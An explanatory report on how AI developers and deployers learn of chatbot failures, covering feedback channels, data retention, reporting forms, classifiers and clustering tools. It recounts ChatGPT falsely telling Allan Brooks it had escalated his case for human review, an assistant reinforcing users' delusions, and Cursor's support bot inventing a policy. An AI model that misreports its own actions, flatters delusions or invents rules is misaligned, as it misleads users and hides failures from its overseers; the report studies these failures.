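# How AI companies learn of and disclose chatbot failures, and what user-published chat logs contribute

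## Failures, chat logs and the parties involved

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text, one word or word fragment at a time. The answers are sometimes wrong, harmful or odd in ways their makers did not intend. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI*, a survey of schemes for reporting AI problems, that companies cannot find every serious fault themselves, particularly once people use a system in ways its makers did not anticipate.

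A company therefore learns of many problems only after release, and some it never learns of. It may find out through a user's complaint, its own monitoring, a screenshot spreading on social media, or a journalist, researcher or lawyer. The main evidence in most of these cases is a chat log, the recorded text of a conversation between a user and an assistant. Some users publish their logs as screenshots, files or share links (web addresses where the company shows a copy of the conversation). Others donate their whole chat history to researchers.

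### Failure, flaw and incident

A *failure* is behaviour of a deployed assistant that its developer did not intend or that breaks the developer's stated policy, whether or not harm follows. For example, if an assistant tells a traveller that the last train leaves at 23:40 when it actually leaves at 23:10, that is a failure even if the traveller checks the station board and gets home.

Longpre and colleagues define a *flaw* as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. In the railway case, the flaw might be that the assistant produces a plausible time whenever its timetable lookup fails, and this flaw would exist even when nobody was asking about trains.

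An *incident* is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, as when the traveller misses the train and pays for a hotel. Because policy violations count, an assistant that insults a user against its developer's rules has arguably caused an incident even if no one is injured or loses money. Laws use a narrower category, the *serious incident*, whose definition varies from law to law.

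A company that counts only incidents misses the case of the traveller who checked the board, even though the same flaw may strand the next traveller.

### Developer and deployer

The developer trains the model. The deployer offers a chatbot to the public, and may build it on another company's model. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT. But if a railway company puts an assistant on its website and pays OpenAI for the model behind it, the railway is the deployer and OpenAI the developer. The railway's software sends text to OpenAI's model through a programming interface (API). A deployer may also reach a model through a cloud company's platform. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic's account of faults in Claude that summer, lists Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms alongside Anthropic's own API as routes by which Claude reaches users.

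The traveller will complain to the railway because its name is on the chat window. The railway wrote the assistant's instructions and can keep the whole conversation, but it cannot retrain the model. OpenAI can change the model but may have no record of the conversation. If an API customer takes its content out of OpenAI's monitoring logs, OpenAI makes that customer responsible for its users' compliance with OpenAI's policies and for any reporting the law requires of the customer. Whoever passes the complaint on to the developer has to give more than the model's name, because developers told Longpre and colleagues that a fix also depends on the version, how the user reached the model and the user's location. Most reporting forms have no standard field for these details.

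### From the user's screen to the model and back

Suppose the traveller opens ChatGPT instead and types "when is the last train home". Before the question reaches the model, the product joins other text to it:

- the system prompt, which is a set of instructions from the developer or deployer that the user normally does not see;
- the earlier turns of the same conversation;
- memories, which are details that the assistant saved from past chats (perhaps the town where the traveller lives);
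- custom instructions, which are the user's standing requests, such as "answer briefly".

Users can switch some of this off. A temporary chat in ChatGPT stays out of the user's history, and the user can choose before the first message whether memories and custom instructions apply, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. OpenAI may still carry over limited safety-related context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. Gemini also uses a rough location, which by default comes from the user's IP address or from the home and work addresses in their account, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

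The model has therefore received much more text than the screen shows. Two travellers who type the same six words can get different answers for reasons neither can see, and a screenshot of either answer omits the added text.

The bundle then goes to a server. Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip, so a fault in the software for one of them can spoil answers for only some users. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a random draw picks among the likely ones. The same bundle can therefore produce a failure the first time it is sent and a good answer the second, which can make a complaint hard to reproduce.

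When a chatbot replies, the company usually keeps a copy of the exchange. Classifiers, programs that label text by whether it shows a given problem, may also score it. If Anthropic's systems flag a chat as breaking its usage rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

### How long the copy lasts and who may read it

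The retention periods below are those the companies stated as of autumn 2026. The periods for ChatGPT come mainly from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Those for Anthropic's business customers come from its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, and those for Google's business customers come from its privacy pages for Workspace office products and from *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the Gemini API.

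| Kind of conversation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years without identifying details if the user allows training | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days for "incognito" chats in business accounts, unless a classifier flags them | 72 hours |
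| Business account | Until the user deletes it or the customer's own policy removes it | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Gemini app: 3, 18 or 36 months, as the administrator decides; 18 by default |
| API | Monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days |

All three companies make exceptions to deletion for legal duties and for security or abuse. In 2025, a court order in the New York Times's lawsuit overrode OpenAI's normal deletion. OpenAI told users that the order did not change its rules on training. If a human reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original.

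Chats linked to user feedback have their own retention periods. When a Claude user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's identity before using it. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the attached chats for up to three years.

Companies restrict which stored chats their staff may read, and why. OpenAI lets a limited number of employees and contractors read consumer chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or troubleshoot the product, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It logs every access. Anthropic bars staff from reading chats by default, with exceptions for chats that the user has sent as feedback and for enforcement of its Usage Policy. If the user allows training, a small number of staff who work on training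 may also see chats, without the user's identity, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. Google routinely has people read a subset of consumer chats to judge whether Gemini's responses were low quality, inaccurate or harmful. For business accounts, it promises no human review without permission.

These rules can leave a chatbot's failures unnoticed. Much of the flagging and review is meant to catch users who misuse a model, and a model that misleads a well-behaved user breaks no usage rule. If Claude invents a timetable, then under Anthropic's wording its staff would see the chat only if the user sent it in or had allowed training. Anthropic's engineers had this problem in 2025. In their post-mortem (a published account of what failed and why), they list the company's privacy controls among the reasons the faults were hard to find, because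 engineers could not freely examine bad answers that users had not reported.

Some business customers arrange for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic narrowed this option for its most capable models, the Mythos class. It now keeps their prompts and outputs for 30 days regardless of any earlier arrangement with the customer, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Reviewers can access the text only through a controlled process, for example after a classifier has flagged it, and they cannot alter the log of their access.

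In August, OpenAI was testing a different approach, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Its system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company a narrowly defined safety signal. Customers have to supply storage that they control. The signal might alert OpenAI to a problem, but an investigator who wanted to read what the assistant wrote would presumably have to ask the customer.

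### How visible a failure is to the user

A developer's chance of hearing about a failure depends a good deal on what the user could see of it.

Some failures are obvious to any user. In late August 2025, a few people who wrote to Claude in English got answers with Thai characters in the middle, because of a fault in the software that picks words. One screenshot was enough to show the problem. Anthropic withdrew the faulty change after eight days. Another fault that summer sent some requests to the wrong servers and only made the answers worse. It ran for thirty days before a fix, and Anthropic found the first complaints hard to tell from the usual ones. The comparison is loose because those complaints had already led Anthropic to open an investigation by late August, which may have helped it catch the Thai characters sooner.

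Flattery is a failure that users may enjoy. If an assistant calls a weak business plan brilliant, the user has little reason to press thumbs-down and some reason to press thumbs-up, so ratings can make flattery look like good performance. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it was too flattering. A stranger who reads such an exchange online will often spot the flattery faster than the user. Developers can also spot it by comparing many conversations, where excessive praise shows up as a pattern.

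An invented fact looks like any other fact. Google warns that such systems can "present inaccurate information as factual". A user who relies on the invented 23:40 train finds out at the station, but one who receives a made-up court case or a wrong date of birth may never find out. Someone has to check the answer against the facts. This could be a specialist, a paid reviewer, a researcher with an answer key or the person about whom the assistant invented something. A classifier that has only the conversation often can't detect the error.

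Other failures are gradual. For example, a man comes to believe that he has discovered a new physics, and an assistant agrees with him a little more each day for several weeks. He has no complaint, and any one exchange may look harmless in a screenshot or to a classifier that scores messages one at a time. Anthropic makes a similar point about misuse when it defends its 30-day rule, arguing that some attacks become visible only across many requests.

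Recognizing a gradual failure requires the whole chat history, which a feedback button may not capture. If a Gemini user has turned off activity saving, Google attaches the last 24 hours of chats to a feedback report. Anthropic attaches the entire related conversation, but not the user's other chats. The user's relatives, a doctor or a court may be the first to see the pattern, if the user kept the logs.

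The stored copy of a chat is most likely to be gone when a failure takes months to surface. Temporary Gemini chats are kept for three days and API logs for a month or two. The speeds in the table are rough estimates, except the one for Anthropic, which began investigating about three weeks after the first complaints in August 2025.

| Channel | Who starts it | Evidence it carries | How fast it arrives | Failures it suits |
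|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's report | The user | A complaint, often with the conversation attached | At once, though Anthropic took about three weeks to act on a pattern | Obvious |
| Company monitoring | The developer or deployer | Stored conversations and classifier scores | Hours to weeks, once somebody looks for the problem | Pleasant; gradual if it covers whole histories |
| Published log | The user, in public | A screenshot, file or share link, without the hidden text | Hours if it spreads | Obvious and pleasant |
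| Journalism | A reporter, often after a tip | Several logs and interviews | Weeks to months | Plausible and gradual |
| Research | An outside tester or academic | Repeated tests or donated chat histories | Weeks to months | Pleasant, plausible and gradual |
| Lawsuit | The user, relatives or an injured third party | Whatever history the user or company still holds | Months to years | Gradual, and plausible where it did harm |

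## Taking in reports from users

The traveller whom an assistant sent to the station for a 23:40 train can complain by pressing the thumbs-down button under the answer, filling in a form or writing to the company's support address. Researchers can also use bounty programmes, in which a company pays outsiders for the faults they report. These channels differ in what evidence they carry, who reads it and which faults they accept.

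### Ratings and feedback commands

A thumbs-down probably sends the company more data than many users realise. When a ChatGPT user rates a single answer, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training, even if the user has opted out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic also keeps the whole chat, along with a business user's custom styles, preferences and model settings, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. The settings help an engineer ask Claude the same question under the same conditions.

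When a user rates a response, Anthropic leaves the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive out of the feedback, unless the user has copied it into the chat. If Claude misreads a spreadsheet in Drive, whoever examines the rating may see the wrong answer without the spreadsheet. Anthropic also removes the user's identity before using the feedback, so presumably nobody can write back to ask what was wrong. Some employees have no rating button because the owner of a company's account can switch it off.

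A thumbs-down without a comment gives little information about the fault. The traveller may have pressed it because the time was wrong, the answer was too long, or they disliked hearing that the last train leaves so early. OpenAI has used ratings in bulk to train its models, reasoning that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Neither company promises in these descriptions that a person will read any particular rating. Ratings are probably more useful for detecting a rise in complaints than for handling a single complaint.

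Sending a report through a feedback command takes the user a little more effort. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, users type "/feedback" to report a problem. Three faults made the tool worse in March and April 2026. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic gave much of the credit for finding the causes to users who had sent reports with this command and people who had posted reproducible examples online.

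### Forms for harmful content

People can use the form at OpenAI's *Report Content* to report possible violations of OpenAI's policies and illegal content. OpenAI asks for any web addresses the reporter has, and sends copyright and trademark disputes to separate forms. Anyone who opens another person's share link can also report the conversation from that page. They describe the problem and choose a reason, and they don't need to be signed in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. Automated systems and a trained team review the reports, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

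The French developer Mistral has a similar form for its assistant, Le Chat. According to Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, the reporter picks a category such as harmful speech or violence, enters the full web address of the content and describes the content. Mistral requires the address so that staff can find the content.

These forms resemble the ones that social networks use to decide whether to take down a post. They suit a published log that contains a threat. The wrong train time is neither illegal nor an obvious breach of policy, so none of the boxes on the form clearly fits the traveller's complaint.

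Users can also report the wrong thing. ChatGPT has custom versions, called GPTs, that other people set up. OpenAI explains that a user who wants to report a whole GPT during a conversation has to choose "GPT" in the report menu, because the other option covers only that conversation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, tested ChatGPT's reporting system in field research and concluded that it fell short of baseline expectations, according to MLex's *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*.

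### Support email

An email to support includes the conversation only if the user pastes it in, attaches an export or sends a link. However, the user can explain the problem and expect an answer. A general help desk or an automated system usually reads the message first, and has to recognise that it is about the model's behaviour rather than a bill or a lost password. OpenAI may also use support conversations to improve its services, including its models, if the user has training switched on.

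### Security and safety bounties

A security bounty rewards people who find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic takes these reports through the bounty platform HackerOne, and OpenAI uses a similar platform, Bugcrowd. Google has its own programme for AI. The evidence consists of what the reporter includes when writing up the fault. Longpre and colleagues found that Google sorts prompt-based attacks into four categories, accepts reports in three of them, and sends complaints about content elsewhere.

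A safety bounty pays people who find ways to get a model past its safety rules, even if the surrounding software works as designed. Anthropic announced an expansion of its model safety bounty in August 2024. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, takes reports about any company's system through its bounty programme, 0DIN.

Both sorts of bounty mostly pay for reports of what a determined person can make a model do. They exclude many of the failures that an ordinary user is likely to meet without attacking the model, such as the invented 23:40 train or an assistant's flattery.

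### What the FLARE-AI survey found

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of the most prominent reporting systems. Developers run four of them (one at Anthropic, one at Google and two at OpenAI). Security bodies, incident databases and other organisations run the other eight, which take reports about any company's system. The researchers recorded what each system accepts, what information it collects and what happens to a report afterwards.

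Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics and nine people who worked for AI developers. Security researchers tested early versions of a new form by reporting real flaws they had already found. None of the groups consulted represented ordinary chatbot users. The survey therefore describes the difficulties of people who know the field, and members of the public probably have a harder time.

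The researchers identified five problems in the design of these systems:

- Reporters do not know where to go. Many AI researchers were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, or unsure which one applied. They were also unclear about anonymity, which only three of the 12 systems allow, and about whether they could publish, which nine allow.
- Scope is ambiguous. Some systems take only vulnerabilities and others only incidents. At OpenAI, more than one channel may cover the same category of fault. The lists of harms and flaws also differ, so staff cannot easily transfer a report from one system to another.
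- The information collected varies widely, from 7 fields to 53, and often lacks the details an engineer needs.
- Reports stay where they land. Eight of the 12 systems involve some coordination with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.
- Few systems give guidance on child sexual abuse material, although a person may break the law merely by possessing the evidence or submitting it.

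People who receive reports told the researchers that they need to know whether the reporter has already made the flaw public or is about to, because this affects what they handle first. Only Google's programme and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, ask reporters about this. Elsewhere, staff may treat a report as private while a screenshot of the same fault is spreading online, so the gap matters especially for published logs.

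The table shows some of the forms the researchers compared, with their own proposal in the last row. MITRE ATLAS is a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems.

| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI programme | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
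| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| CERT | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and all incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Hazards, vulnerabilities and all incidents | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

### One form for every recipient

The people who file reports wanted short forms, while the people who receive them wanted enough detail to act. A researcher may give up halfway through 53 questions, but an engineer who gets only seven answers might not be able to tell which version of the model was at fault.

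FLARE-AI is the researchers' attempt at a compromise. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow, so the traveller would not have to answer questions about attackers. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the form stops the ordinary submission and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. Only six fields are compulsory, but reporters can fill in up to 30 to give more detail.

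The reporter can then download the finished report without sending it to anyone, and FLARE-AI does not store it by default. They can also send it to several recipients at once, chosen from dozens of developers, databases and security agencies. If the report names a model, the software adds its developer and other suitable bodies to the list of recipients. The report is in a standard machine-readable format, so a recipient's software can sort it without anyone retyping it.

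This should save work for a researcher who has found an attack that succeeds against four companies' models. It is less clear whether it helps with missing detail, since the traveller may not know which model the railway uses. A button inside the chat product has an advantage here because the company can attach the version and settings automatically, as Anthropic does with settings. The researchers accept that some recipients will still need to ask follow-up questions, and they warn that without access controls, people could abuse mass distribution.

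There is little evidence of uptake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in developing the form, and several partner organisations have committed to connecting their systems. After sessions with security researchers, the team clarified confusing terms and added missing "unknown" options. But Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether the form leads to more reports or faster responses.

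### The emails of March 2025

One of the most important warnings that OpenAI received came by email, and a better reporting form would not have helped with it. In March 2025, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders got an influx of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes what happened next. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into the matter. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that this put the new behaviour "on our radar".

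The reports reached the top of OpenAI, and someone there noticed that they were odd. But the company's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The company did not see how widespread the problem was.

OpenAI also had evidence that month from a study its researchers had done with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers considered prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but were unsure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI did not pursue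 the idea for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had fared.

In August, about five months after the emails, OpenAI released GPT-5, which pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some of the delay may have been unavoidable, since a new model takes a long time to build and test, but a reminder to take a break is a much smaller change. The New York Times eventually found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. It's hard to know how many of these crises an earlier response would have prevented, as some may have begun before the emails arrived.

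The emails would also have been easy to misfile because the senders were not complaining. A support agent sorting messages into complaints and praise might well have put "your chatbot understands me as nobody else does" with the praise. Staff who take in reports need to recognise an alarming message from a happy user, and they need someone to send it to.

### Allan Brooks's attempts to report

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, who ran a recruiting business in Ontario, that he had discovered a new mathematics that could break the encryption behind global payments. The conversation lasted about three weeks and ran to more than a million words. Brooks stopped believing in the discovery after Google's Gemini put the chance that it was real close to zero. He then tried to alert OpenAI, both through ChatGPT and by email.

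ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When Brooks asked for proof, it claimed that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". None of this was true. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, discovered the false claims when he studied the full chats, according to Nolan (2025). Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew of no function that let ChatGPT escalate a conversation, but ChatGPT was so insistent that he asked the company whether it had added one. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

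The chatbot probably promised to escalate because language models produce plausible text, and such a promise is a plausible reply to an upset customer. These promises still do serious damage to reporting, because a user who believes that staff already have the case has little reason to contact them. Brooks did write to them, but another user might not have.

His emails to support also had little effect. He offered full transcripts and warned that others might be less lucky, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He allegedly received automated replies and had to write several times before a person answered. That person agreed that the case went beyond ordinary errors and revealed "a critical failure in the safeguards". Nolan reports that Adler found the replies largely generic or misdirected. They included advice on personalisation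 settings, and support did not escalate the case to the Trust & Safety team.

The complaint gives only Brooks's side, and Adler's account is not fully independent of it because he worked from Brooks's chats. Still, both accounts agree that Brooks sent detailed reports and that the early replies missed the point. If both are right, at least one support agent eventually understood how serious the case was, but the case still did not reach the people who could act on it. Altman had forwarded the emails about strange conversations roughly two months before Brooks tried to report his own. If OpenAI had told its support staff what to look for, they might have recognised the pattern.

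OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress with help from mental health experts. It also mentioned breaks in long sessions. None of this addresses ChatGPT's false promises to escalate or OpenAI's handling of Brooks's emails.

Adler recommends that companies staff their support teams properly and stop misleading users about what their chatbots can do. A chatbot's false claims that it has escalated a report seem easier to fix than understaffing. A developer can train the model, or instruct it in the system prompt, to say that it cannot file reports and to direct users to a working form. The developer then has to test whether the model still does this after hundreds of messages, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

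### When the chatbot belongs to another company

A report takes a longer route when the user reaches the chatbot through a deployer. In April 2025, customers of the programming tool Cursor were being logged out when they switched between devices. One of them wrote to support and got an email from "Sam" saying that Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature" (quoted in eWeek). Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, had no such policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam was a chatbot that had made the policy up.

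The customer had reported a software bug, and the bot replied by email that the behaviour was intended. A reply like that can close a case without anyone at the company learning of the bug or the false answer. A post on Reddit and Hacker News, two discussion sites that many programmers read, made the matter public. Other customers said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

Michael Truell, one of Anysphere's founders, then apologised on both sites and said no such policy existed. He said the company used AI-assisted replies as the first filter for support email and would now label them, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The customer got a refund. A timing fault on slow connections apparently caused the logouts, and the company fixed it. The public AI Incident Database lists the false policy as *Incident 1039*.

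Anysphere could correct the policy and label the emails itself. But if Sam had kept inventing policies after Anysphere gave it the right ones, Anysphere, like the railway, would have needed the developer's help. A customer who read Sam's email could hardly have known which developer that was, and at first did not know that Sam was a bot. Only the deployer can link the complaint to the developer, because it has the complaint and knows which model it used.

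Deployers that use OpenAI's models can send feedback from the Playground, a page where API customers try out prompts. According to OpenAI, if the deployer's organisation has enabled sharing, clicking thumbs-down there gives the option of sending OpenAI the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files. To report a customer's complaint this way, the deployer would presumably have to recreate the failure in the Playground first, which takes work and may not succeed if the failure depends on chance. It is safer for the deployer to keep the original exchange with its system prompt and model version. OpenAI's copy may have expired by the time the complaint has passed through a help desk and an engineering team.

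### What a competent intake looks like

Suppose the railway and its developer handle the traveller's complaint well. The traveller presses "report a problem" beside the answer and types "this train does not exist". The railway acknowledges the report immediately. The acknowledgement can be automatic, provided it is true. It should confirm that the report has arrived, and should mention review by a person only once someone is reviewing it.

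The acknowledgement includes a case number. The traveller can quote it when sending a photograph of the station board, and the engineer can use it to find the stored conversation. It also lets someone check later when the company first heard of the fault. Brooks had no evidence that a report existed except the chatbot's statement, and a genuine case number would have let him ask support about it. For privacy, the company can store the traveller's name separately from the conversation, as long as someone with permission can still write back.

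The product automatically records the model version, time, settings and system prompt, because the traveller shouldn't have to supply facts they can't see. The railway also exempts the conversation from routine deletion while the case is open, and asks whether the traveller has posted it anywhere.

Someone must then decide who can fix the fault. If the timetable lookup failed, the report goes to the railway's engineers. If the lookup returned 23:10 and the model wrote 23:40, the railway sends the full exchange and the case number to the model's developer. If a user says the assistant has revealed a secret about the universe, the message should go to staff who deal with psychological harm, whether or not the user is complaining. The support desk needs the names of these teams in advance and the authority to interrupt them.

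An outsider can test much of this without access to the company's files. They can report a real but harmless fault, then note whether they receive a case number, how long a person takes to reply, and whether that person asks a question that shows they read the conversation.

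## Searching the conversations a company already holds

The railway learns from one complaint that its assistant sent a traveller to a train that doesn't exist, but not how many other people got the same answer and didn't complain. Users who enjoy a failure, such as flattery, may never complain. A company has to search its stored conversations to find these cases.

AI companies hold too many conversations for people to read them all. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes Anthropic's tool for analysing them, mentions millions of messages a day. Companies therefore have programs do most of the reading. A program can label conversations one at a time, group summaries of many conversations, count how often a word or behaviour appears across model versions, or replay old conversations with a new model. These methods differ mainly in how much staff need to know about a failure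 before they can find it. None of them can search conversations the company didn't store.

### Labelling one conversation at a time

To build a classifier, staff first write a definition of the problem, such as signs of mania, with examples of what counts. The classifier is often a general language model given the definition and the conversation. People label a test set by hand, and staff compare the classifier's labels with the hand labels before running it on real traffic.

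Staff therefore have to describe the failure in advance. A classifier for mania will pass over an invented train time however often it occurs.

Classifiers also make systematic mistakes that their designers did not expect. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model score conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared the scores with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. The scores and flags mostly agreed (the correlation across groups of conversations was 0.71). But the classifiers often flagged requests for help with a CV, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details and Anthropic bans tracking individuals. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of one group of "unconstrained" role-play conversations. The researchers treated the model's scores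 as correct, so the comparison could not reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers both made.

### Why most flags for a rare failure are wrong

Suppose a company holds 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 contain a certain failure. Its classifier catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations.

- Among the 1,000 failures, it flags 900 and misses 100.
- Among the 999,000 other conversations, it flags 9,990.
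- Staff receive 10,890 flags, of which 900, or about 8%, are right.

The share of failures that a classifier catches is its *recall*, here 90%. The share of its flags that are right is its *precision*, here 8%. If p is the share of conversations with the failure, r the recall and f the share of other conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, then

precision = pr / (pr + f(1 − p)).

Precision is low because the failure is rare. Perfect recall would raise it only to 9%, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

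Whether 8% is good enough depends on how the company uses the flags. An investigator looking for examples has to read about 12 flagged conversations to find a failure, instead of about 1,000 picked at random. But a company that automatically suspended every flagged user would be wrong about 11 times out of 12. Ignoring the flags is also risky, because lawsuits against OpenAI have cited messages that its systems had flagged.

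Counting flags is a poor way to estimate how common the failure is, because the 10,890 flags are almost 11 times the true number of failures. The company can correct for this by calculating the true share as (flagged share − f) / (r − f), but a small error in f can change the result substantially. If the company believed that its false-alarm rate was 1.05% when it was really 1%, it would estimate about 440 failures instead of 1,000. To measure the rate that precisely, people would have to label roughly 150,000 ordinary conversations by hand.

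Having people read a random 1,000 of the flags would take much less work. About 83 would mark real failures, enough for the company to estimate the number of failures it had caught to within about a fifth. It would still need a separate estimate of how many it had missed.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In March 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, but by October it was publishing estimates of how many users showed them. The table gives the estimates from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column applies them to 800 million weekly users, the minimum that *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives for ChatGPT.

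| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including less explicit suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially, and warns that small differences in measurement can affect them a lot. It gives no precision, recall or margin of error. If its system wrongly flagged seven users in 10,000, those mistakes alone would produce the entire estimate for psychosis and mania. The figures show that such conversations are numerous enough to need attention, but I would not rely on the second digit of any of them.

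The table also counts users in distress, not failures. ChatGPT fails when it answers such a user badly, for example by agreeing that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. OpenAI estimated that, in real users' conversations, an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% for severe mental health symptoms and for self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It didn't say how often such responses still occurred, so readers can't work out how many people received one.

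OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI built these tests around cases in which its existing models had fallen short, so the 27% score does not mean that the earlier model failed most distressed users. The scores also depend on what counts as a good answer, and clinicians who judged whether responses were desirable agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

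### Grouping summaries to find unexpected patterns

Anthropic built Clio to find things that nobody had thought to define. Staff choose a question, such as "what task did the user ask for?", and the tool then works in five steps:

1. Claude answers the question for each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Another program converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm uses these to sort the conversations into groups.
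3. The tool discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Claude looks at samples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary. A further check removes groups whose summaries contain private information.
5. The tool arranges the groups under broader headings, which staff can browse.

An analyst might see that a few thousand conversations concerned late trains, without seeing who had them or what anyone wrote. Analysts don't have to guess the answers in advance, but they do have to choose the question, and that choice matters a great deal. If they ask only about the user's task, the invented 23:40 train will be grouped with ordinary timetable requests. Asking whether the user disputed a fact gives the failure a better chance of forming its own group.

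Clio found a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but many accounts were asking for keywords on the same topic. For such safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It identified the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio cannot find a failure that happens only once, however serious, because it reports only patterns that many conversations share.

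Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and published more cautious advice on using it. The 94% came from sorting conversations by topic, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original tests did not cover questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions. If asked what Claude did wrong, Claude will find a fault in every conversation unless it can answer "nothing notable". Summaries can also make small faults sound worse, for example by labelling a correct answer "overconfidence" because it lacked a caveat. Two runs on the same data will produce different groups of conversations. Anthropic therefore recommends using classifiers to measure how common a behaviour is, and groups to understand what it consists of.

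*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a related method that OpenAI has used. Language models searched for conversations in which the user became more upset or discouraged, assessed whether ChatGPT had done something to cause this, and grouped the problems they found. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave.

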